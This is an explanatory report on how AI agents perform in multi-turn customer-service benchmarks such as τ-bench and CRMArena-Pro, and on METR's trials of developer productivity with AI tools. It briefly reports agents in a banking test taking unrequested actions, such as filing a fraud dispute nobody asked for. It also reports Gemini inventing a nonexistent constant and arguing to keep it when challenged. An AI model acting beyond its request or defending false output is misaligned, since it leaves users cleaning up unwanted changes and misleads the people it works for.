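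Reminders recovered part of the loss. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four kinds of task when it got the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it got the instruction in pieces. Repeating everything at the end of the conversation raised the average to 76.6, but in practice nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repeating everything so far in each new message raised it only to 65.3. The paper advises people whose chat has gone wrong to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message. Someone using a chatbot can do that, but an airline can't ask its passengers to.

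Long exchanges didn't always lower the models' scores. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores hardly changed, because each new sentence left the earlier translation intact. Models struggle when a late detail changes the whole answer, as the melting does in Jay's problem. An agent faces the same sort of difficulty when it has to choose a salesperson by a rule it hasn't yet seen.

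Later research only partly supports Marcus's prediction that such errors will persist. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the losses to misread intentions rather than a basic lack of ability, and argues that making models bigger won't be enough. In the study, adding a step that rewrites a user's vague messages as explicit instructions reduced the losses.

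Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, largely trained this weakness out of small open models. Each model practised on instructions given in pieces while trying to match its own behaviour when it saw everything at once. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Chen and colleagues also wrote, in May 2026, that even the leading models still did worse when information came in pieces. The gap remained a year after Laban and colleagues measured it, but it looks much more like a shortfall in training than a permanent limit.

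### Doing it right every time

A company with thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. In *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this consistency. They worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

Their test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets the company's written policy and commands for reading and changing its database, then talks to a customer played by GPT-4. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if it makes the return, changes nothing else in the database, and includes both sums, $54.04 and $41.64, in its messages.

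The measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds on c of n tries, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent succeeds on three tries out of four. Its pass^1 is 3/4, or 75%, which is the ordinary success rate. Its pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%, because only three of the six possible pairs of tries contain no failure. Its pass^4 is zero.

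In June 2024, the best agent, running on GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the average chance of completing a task in all eight tries, was below 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some requests and poor on others.

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures. In more than half, the agent filled in a command wrongly or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In about a quarter, it misapplied the shop's rules. In most of the others, it did only part of what the customer wanted, such as correcting the address on one order but not the rest.

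### Scores in 2026

Sierra published a second version of the test in June 2025 and a third in March 2026. The second version added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to talk them through fixing their phones.

Leading models now do well on the older tasks. Yano, Hirako and colleagues reported in *J-tau* (October 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 85.3% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the shop tasks and 82.7% of the telecom tasks in English. On their Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%. These scores are averages over three tries, so they don't measure consistency.

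Faulty tasks cause some of the remaining failures. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and shop tasks were faulty. In some, the simulated customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent had to guess. With stricter scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95.1% of the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8% of the six faulty ones.

They also found a scoring flaw that inflated weak models' results. The original scoring left out tries in which a model repeatedly returned nothing, instead of counting them as failures. Correcting this lowered the score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3% to 28.7% on the airline tasks, but made little difference to the strongest models. Some developers fix known errors in the test before publishing their scores, as *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes. Scores from different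 companies may therefore not come from exactly the same test.

Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) is a harder test, set in a bank. While the customer waits, the agent has to find the relevant policies among 698 documents, about 18 of which are needed for a typical task. When Sierra launched the test in March, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Giving the agents the right documents raised the best score to only about 40%, so searching was just part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, so consistency improved faster than average success in relative terms. Sierra found that many models carried out the correct steps and then added unrequested ones, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card, which someone would have to find and undo if the agent had been left unsupervised.

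The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same test, and its undated *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranking puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

| Test | Published | Model | Success rate | Succeeds on every try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (eight tries) |
| τ-bench, airline | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | not given |
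| τ-bench, shop | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | not given |
| τ-bench, airline | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | not given |
| Banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (four tries) |
| Banking | Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four tries) |
| Banking | Undated | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | not given |

Agents that talk to customers aloud have improved even faster. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when the best text agents scored about 85%.

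None of these tests has a single-turn version, so they can't show whether the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance has narrowed. They do show that agents now complete most routine requests in conversation, which they could not in 2024, but still fail about half of the more complicated ones. The version of CRMArena-Pro published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 has the same headline figures, 58% and 35%, which are still results for models from early 2025.

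### Simulated customers, plain agents and a company with something to sell

Language models played the customers in all these conversations. The Salesforce researchers found one mistake by the simulated customer in the 20 failed conversations they read, which is a small sample. The instructions given to the simulated customer also contained an error. One example in them rewrites a question about the shortest handling time as a question about the longest, so an agent that correctly answered the rewritten question would be marked wrong.

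Mistakes like that make agents look worse than they are, but the larger bias seems to go the other way, at least on τ-bench. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulated customers were politer and wordier, gave their details up front and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of the people's.

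Those people were paid volunteers acting out a script, and they all dealt with the same agent, so the size of the gap would probably be different for real passengers with real bookings. Still, the gap is a reason to lower the 85% scores above somewhat before applying them to the public.

People also disagreed with the automatic marking. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The people aren't always right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that broke the shop's rules. But a success rate on such a test is only a rough guide to how many customers would be satisfied.

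The findings of Zhou and colleagues can't be applied to CRMArena-Pro without adjustment, because CRMArena-Pro's simulated customers were instructed to hold information back. They also had information that no real customer would have, such as the company's rules for assigning leads. A real business would put those rules in the agent's instructions, as τ-bench does, or somewhere the agent could look them up. Part of the drop from 58% to 35% therefore comes from an obstacle that a competent company would quickly remove. Laban and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that conversation itself causes trouble, because their simulated users held back only what a person might plausibly mention late.

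The agents were also generic. Each was a general-purpose model in a basic scaffold with two ways of querying the database, and nobody had adapted it to either company. Salesforce has a commercial interest in that limitation, because it sells AI agents to the companies that use its CRM. The paper concluded that, outside workflow execution, agents would need better-trained models or better-designed software around them, and Salesforce sells such software. That doesn't make the scores wrong. The researchers published the tasks and the code, so a rival could check them, and the results from Laban and colleagues, half of whom also worked at Salesforce, are consistent with them. But the test has no score for an agent that a company has built for the job with its own rules and tools, which is the kind a business would buy.

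## The 2025 trial that found developers slower with AI tools

TheAgentCompany and CRMArena-Pro graded agents working alone, whereas METR's trial, published in July 2025, timed people. In an email quoted by Marcus (2025) in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, METR said it wanted to know how close AI was to automating the job of a research engineer at an AI company. People often suggested asking those companies' employees how much faster AI made them, but METR wanted to measure it.

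Becker and colleagues gave another reason for measuring time saved in their notes to the developers they recruited. Models tend to go quickly from failing nearly all of a benchmark to passing nearly all of it, after which its scores are of little use. Time saved is informative over a wider range of model ability, because even a weak model can help somebody a little.

### Sixteen developers and their own tasks

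METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one people filled in a survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 with long records on their projects. Several dropped out early. METR also discarded the work of three people, two because their projects had stopped development and one for widespread cheating. The remaining 16 had spent an average of five years on their projects and made about 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and included the Haskell compiler and scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library.

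The developers listed their tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything large into pieces of about two hours or less. For each task, they wrote down how long they expected it to take with AI and without it. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Of the finished tasks, AI was allowed on 136 and forbidden on 110.

On the AI tasks, developers could use any tools or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands, and briefly trained them to use it. On the other tasks they had to switch off even AI autocomplete, though they could still use a search engine. METR paid them $150 an hour for both kinds of task. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long they worked before submitting a change and how long they spent on corrections after another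 developer's review. If using AI had led them to submit careless code, the extra time spent fixing it should have appeared in the second figure.

One of the 16 developers, Domenic Denicola, later wrote about taking part. He maintains jsdom, a JavaScript library that imitates much of a web browser. He worked through 19 tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI, and recorded 31 hours of his screen. He wrote that the recording kept him from drifting off to other things because someone was always watching.

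### From 246 timings to one percentage

The AI tasks took 34% longer on average than the others. But chance had dealt the AI pile slightly harder work. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which estimates AI's effect among tasks of the same expected length:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

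T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. ε is the variation the rest of the formula doesn't explain. Because the formula uses logarithms, β measures a percentage change, so four extra minutes on a 20-minute bug fix count as much as 24 extra minutes on a two-hour feature. A β of about 0.174 gives the published result, since e^0.174 is 1.19, or 19% more time. The published slowdown is therefore smaller than the one from a plain comparison of averages.

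Here is what the percentages mean for a task that takes one hour without AI:

| Whose figure | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 |
| METR's measurement | +19% | 71 |
| Confidence interval, low end | +2% | 61 |
| Confidence interval, high end | +39% | 83 |

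The developers thought afterwards that AI had saved them 12 minutes in the hour, but it had added 11. Their forecasts did predict fairly well which tasks would be long, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save a third of the time or more. They could tell which tasks AI would help with more, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help on all of them.

The 19% is an average, and individual results differed widely. Three quarters of the developers lost time with AI, while the rest gained.

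### Where the extra time went

To see how developers spent their time, METR paid people to label what was happening in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After it removed faulty recordings and cases of cheating, 74 tasks remained, 44 of them with AI.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output, and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took about 4%. On the 71-minute task above, that would be about six minutes of review and cleanup and three of waiting, not counting time spent writing prompts.

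The labels probably understate the time lost. Newman (2025), who had early access to the study, noted in *Not So Fast* that short videos were cheaper to label. As a result, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns went unlabelled.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of the AI's code, and all said they had to modify the code they accepted. More than half often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before deleting all of its work and writing the code himself.

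Denicola had the same trouble with a large batch of tests. The models did not follow the conventions of the project's existing tests, so he kept checking the output and rewording his prompt. He would eventually get three or four good tests in a row, but then the model would make a bizarre error and he would have to start a new session. He had expected the job to take an hour, and it took four hours and 20 minutes. On another task, Google's Gemini added a numbered constant that does not exist in the web standard he was implementing, and responded to his objections with arguments for keeping it.

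The slowdown is odd because the developers were free not to use AI. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism is part of the reason, since someone who believes a tool is saving time will keep using it. Some developers may also have accepted working more slowly because using AI was more pleasant. Denicola found guiding an agent through repetitive work more fun than typing it out, though he doubted it was quicker. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

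### Explanations that hold up and explanations that don't

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. Two of the five are over-optimism and unreliable AI output, and the other three concern the setting.

One explanation for the slowdown is that the developers were already expert in the work. For later tasks, METR asked them to rate how often they had done that type of task. AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well. A developer setting up Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who looked after a specialised part of his project, saw "no way agent mode can do better than me".

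The AI also performed worse because the projects were large. One developer reported that in a large reorganisation of code it had "introduced as many errors as it fixed". The last cause is that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer may remember that a line that looks redundant handles data from an old version of the program, which an AI tool seeing the code for the first time would not know.

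The table shows what METR found when it checked the main alternatives.

| Possible explanation | Evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | 24% slowdown among developers who used similar editors with and without AI | Unlikely |
| Developers broke the rules | Banned AI use in 3 of 54 recordings | Unlikely |
| Developers abandoned the hard tasks when they couldn't use AI | 21% slowdown among those who left nothing unfinished | Unlikely |
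| Developers misreported their times | 25% slowdown by length of recording, 24% by self-report on the same tasks | Unlikely |
| The models were out of date | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best | Unlikely |
| AI led developers to do more than the task required | 47% more code per forecast hour, possibly by chance, but less slowdown among those who reported doing extra | Unclear |
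| AI-assisted code needed more repair after review | 15 minutes of corrections against 9, possibly by chance | Unclear |
| Developers used AI more than they normally would | Some said so, but those who used it normally also lost time | Unclear |

With so few tasks, splitting the data like this can easily produce patterns by chance. Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis suggestive, and their evidence for any single cause is much weaker than their evidence for the slowdown.

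### Sample size, pay and practice

The trial had only 16 developers, and Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk to AI engineers, agreed that a small study should change people's minds only a little. The confidence interval is also a little too narrow. It came out somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues repeatedly resampled developers as well as tasks, to account for the chance of having recruited different people. The low end of the original interval was 2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero.

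Hourly pay may have encouraged developers to let the AI run while they relaxed. METR had considered bonuses for finished tasks, but feared that developers would split up their work or lower their standards to earn them. Becker said hourly pay was meant to resemble ordinary employment, and that he saw nothing in the recordings that persuaded him people were dawdling.

Most of the argument was about how much practice the developers had with the tools. The programmer Simon Willison noted that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor before. He suspected the trial had mainly measured the slowdown from learning a tool that is much harder to learn than people expect. There was some support for this in the paper, since the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked faster with AI.

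Nate Rush, one of the paper's lead researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with similar or less experience, so inexperience could not explain why this study's result differed. The outside experts also knew how much experience the developers had, and still forecast that AI would save a lot of time. Rush added that heavy AI users may become worse at programming without it, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. But he accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, and that his study could not detect them.

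The evidence for a steep learning curve then got weaker. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding his tasks to the experienced group reduces its speedup from about 25% to roughly zero. The slowdown also did not shrink when the researchers left out each developer's first eight AI tasks. Denicola, who was new to agents, thought a short training session was plenty. Inexperience may still account for some of the 19% slowdown, but two people are too few to show that experts would have been faster.

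Critics called the setting unusual, as METR had itself. Becker and colleagues expected AI to do better on small new projects and in code that the developer doesn't know. An earlier experiment had found a 56% speedup, but its participants built a very basic web server from scratch and could see the tests it had to pass. Other studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, lists METR's trial as the first independent randomized trial in its collection. The trial is therefore unusually good evidence, but it covers an atypical group of developers, who did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. METR's later trial with newer tools leans towards a speedup.

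### Ben Recht's objection

The computer scientist Ben Recht made a more basic objection, that the experiment's design could not support a precise percentage. Randomization gives a clean comparison only if allowing AI on one task has no effect on the others. These developers chose the order of their tasks and sometimes worked on several at once. If one of them did the tasks without AI on Saturday mornings, when fresh, and left the AI tasks for the evening, the AI tasks would take longer even if AI made no difference. Recht also objected that the regression applies the same AI effect to every developer. He would have reported only the average times and how widely they varied, and he asked METR to release the raw data.

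Becker and colleagues had considered whether the order in which developers did their tasks skewed the result. No developer reported choosing an order that would do so, but the researchers could not rule it out. They had also calculated the effect in four other ways, including one that gives each developer a separate baseline, and got similar results. METR has since published the full dataset.

Recht is right that the interval accounts for chance but not for this kind of bias. His preferred summary, the plain averages, would not help the case for AI because it shows the 34% gap. His objection is a good reason to doubt the precision of the 19% figure, but a weaker reason to think the tools saved time. He drew a modest lesson from the study, that people are much too optimistic about how much time these tools will save them.

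### The sturdier finding

METR largely agreed with him about the lesson. In its August 2025 post on how it had presented the trial, METR called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown. The one-hour task shows why. At the favourable end of the interval, AI adds only one minute, so a little bad luck could have produced the whole slowdown. But the developers believed they had finished in 48 minutes, 13 minutes less than even the favourable end, and it would take a far larger error to produce that gap.

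METR still kept the slowdown in its chart title. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, and it had recently published evidence of agents completing longer and longer tasks. Part of its reasoning was that if those beliefs were wrong, hiding a result that contradicted them would mislead the public.

The developers' 20% estimate comes from an exit survey in which each of them gave a single number for all their AI tasks together, and they might have judged better one task at a time. Still, a company collects the same kind of overall impression when it asks its staff whether AI helps. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, concluded within days that people's opinions about their own productivity are often inaccurate. The post also raised the question of whether happier programmers might be worth the 19% slowdown.

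### A trial of assistants as evidence about agents

The press mostly reported the trial as a story about productivity, and Fortune retold it as the tortoise and the hare. Marcus wrote that if the finding was general and other researchers could replicate it, it was "a serious blow to generative AI’s flagship use case".

Others took the trial as evidence about whether AI can replace people. In *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, a post on a Bucknell University website, the writer wanted the paper in the news feeds of chief executives who hoped to shrink their workforces with AI. In *An earlier METR study placed AI tools in a more positive light*, a newsletter post, top-carbon-chauvinist tied the slowdown to METR's research on agents working alone. The writer argued that those agents succeeded only half the time, which made them "essentially useless" without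 a person, and that this seemed to be why the developers had lost time.

That argument misreads the 50%. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of finishing alone. METR chose 50% as the threshold, and the models do much better on shorter tasks. Becker said in his talk that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly every task that takes a person under about four minutes.

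Developers in the trial used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI. They ran it on one task at a time and stepped in when it failed, so the result reflects their skill and patience as well as the model's ability.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) separately tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet working unsupervised, in a basic scaffold, on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers then read 15 of its attempts as a project's reviewer would and found none they could have accepted without changes. Even the four that had passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most of them had poor documentation or formatting.

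The sample is small, and large projects like these are stricter than most. But 0 out of 15 is direct evidence that an early-2025 agent could not do this work unsupervised. This smaller, less famous study therefore supports a criticism of AI autonomy better than the 19% slowdown, which was measured in developers using AI tools.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring one of the agent's attempts up to standard, or 26 minutes if the attempt had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken 78 minutes on average to do the tasks themselves. By these figures, repairing the agent's work should have been quicker than starting from nothing, yet the developers in the trial were slower with AI.

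Part of the answer is probably that METR's reviewers had the maintainer's finished solution beside them, so they could see what was wrong, while a developer in the middle of a task has to find the faults first. Becker said people might need AI suggestions to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they could accept them without much checking. He also pointed out that the parts of a job depend on one another. Even if AI does the first half faster, the developer must work out how it was done before doing the second, and it may be quicker to write both.

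## The repeat of the developer trial and why its numbers are weak

METR started a second trial in August 2025, a month after it published its finding of a slowdown, to see how the effect of AI was changing. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited another 47 from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository is the store of code for one project). METR assigned the tasks in the same way as before. By then many open-source developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

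Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results of the repeat trial in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Most of the post explains why the results are unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 (61 to 83) |
| The 10 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 (37 to 65) |
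| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 (51 to 65) |

The intervals for the original group and the returning developers overlap only in the range of 2% to 9% more time, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole change. But both late-2025 intervals include zero. The new recruits also gained less than the returning developers, which is a little odd because some recruits worked on small new projects, where METR had expected AI to help more.

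### Developers who would not give up AI

Recruiting was harder the second time. A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks developers refused mainly because they now expected more from AI, though the lower pay probably contributed.

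Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken 20 hours by hand.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks missing from a study differ from those in it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six of them take 90 minutes each and the other four take 40, so all ten take 700 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 30%. If the developer never submits the four, for fear of having to do them by hand, the researchers see only the other six, which take 540 minutes instead of 600, and they report a saving of 10%.

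The estimate in this example is wrong even though nobody has cheated or misreported anything and the coin flips are fair. Recruiting more developers wouldn't fix this, because if they all held back the same kind of task, the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong answer.

The real distortion is probably smaller than in the example, because METR judged that a minority of developers and tasks were missing. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, so METR thinks its estimates are likely to be lower bounds on the time AI saves.

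Some other problems are harder to assign a direction:

- Some developers didn't finish tasks once METR had forbidden AI on them, and one finished none of these. If they gave up on tasks that turned out to be hard, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.
- Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing and checking an agent, and 50 minutes on an unrelated job while it works, could reasonably log either ten minutes or an hour.
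- Some said that the finished work differed in quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depending on whether they could use AI. Others said they now chose different kinds of task, ones that suited agents. A comparison of times misses both changes.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

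### How much could the missing tasks matter?

A blogger who writes as TFD reanalysed METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated that the 57 developers took 6% less time on average with AI. They saved 12% of their time on tasks where they had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%.

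TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable parts of the data METR did collect. This gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

The exercise is useful mainly for showing what someone has to believe to get from METR's data to the much larger gains that some developers report. Even generous assumptions based on the submitted tasks don't come close to a 50% time saving, so the withheld tasks would have to be of a different kind to reach it. The developer who avoided the 20-hour jobs described tasks of that kind, with a saving of 90%, but nobody timed them.

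### An 18% boost, or an unchanged slowdown

Some posts took the repeat as proof that AI now makes programmers 18% faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this. The figure comes from ten people, and its interval runs from a large speedup to a modest slowdown. METR's quarterly summary, *Progress Report* (2026), may have slightly encouraged the misreading. It said the new data suggested that recent models cause "material acceleration", a firmer phrase than any in the original post, though it also called the method unreliable.

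*Vibe Coding*, the August 2026 review that praised the first trial's design, wrongly reported that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". The estimate moved by 37 percentage points, from 19% more time to 18% less. METR's wording probably caused the error. It wrote of "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. Read literally, the phrase means an 18% slowdown, which is almost the same as the first result.

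Marcus had said the slowdown would be a serious blow if other researchers could replicate it. METR's own attempt did not replicate it. Critics can still cite the 19% slowdown as a measurement of early-2025 tools, but not of later ones. No one has a precise speedup figure to replace it.

Bowley's broader reservation was that open-source contributors working through separate tasks are a narrow sample of software development, most of which happens in teams. He cited a report by CircleCI, which makes a tool for automatically testing and releasing software. The report found that developers were producing code faster, but less of it was reaching production and releases were becoming less stable. He thinks AI benefits teams with good testing and release habits, but that these teams are a small minority. If so, developers could save time on every task without any gain for their company.

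### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

With its experiment in trouble, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. One question asked how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as replacements.

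Gains in speed can be larger than gains in value because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. The academic spends the other 36 hours on their usual work. Measured by speed, they have done 156 hours of work in 40, or 3.9 times as much as in a normal week. But they would not have spent three weeks making the website by hand. If it is worth eight hours of their usual work, the value of the week rises by 10%, from 40 hours to 44.

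METR had several reasons to doubt even the lower figures:

- The developers in its first trial had misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.
- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.
- Two of the questions about value should have produced nearly the same answers and didn't.
- METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the view that they were closer to the truth, though it accepts that they may have overcorrected.
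- Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated it.

Respondents also said that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was in the middle of the first trial, in which METR measured AI slowing developers down. The respondents were different people doing different work, so they could have been right, but the developers in the trial were just as sure that AI was helping them.

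METR has been equally strict about a survey used as reassuring evidence. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence for it, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

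### Estimates from the code itself

Another approach is to look at what programmers produce, and *Vibe Coding* collects company figures on this. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. Agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week with no human-written code. These figures don't measure how much time anyone saved.

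Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex. It had three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce every accepted change without AI, then took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each person on each day. Amy Deng at METR had developed the method. METR's *Notes* describe how she used it to put an upper limit on the time METR staff had saved, based on 5,305 records of their work with Claude Code.

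| Quarter | Days of work examined | Worth at least 12 hours | Worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so the last column is hard to explain without AI. Epoch's headline comparison is between 2% and 8%, but the 2% represents only two days. The rise from the second half of 2025 is steeper and is better evidence. It came after the months that METR's second trial mainly covered, so if other projects followed the same pattern, METR's results were already going out of date when it published them.

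Epoch presents its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something simpler. The models' estimates also varied, and for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Engineers who build a coding agent are probably among its most skilled users, but even for them, 75% of days in the latest quarter came to less than 12 hours of estimated work.

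Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from a figure that Anthropic had published. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa used a standard economic formula in which output depends on both coding and everything else:

U = M^β

U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

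Eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4 times. When Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code, the increase fell to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. His central estimate is about 2.5 times, and others at METR disagree with him.

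Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and would stop producing code once it was no longer worth the effort. But the developers in the first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience, which he says Anthropic's staff have long since overcome. However, METR found little sign that inexperience explained the slowdown, and Kwa himself notes that coding with AI may be fun enough that people do too much of it.

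### Trials in which everyone keeps AI

In its February post, METR listed other designs it might try. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions might persuade more people to take part. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would stop developers from picking tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. METR could also give everybody the same task.

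METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI, which removed most of the reason to refuse to take part. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Counting only active human time also avoids the question of what to log while an agent works.

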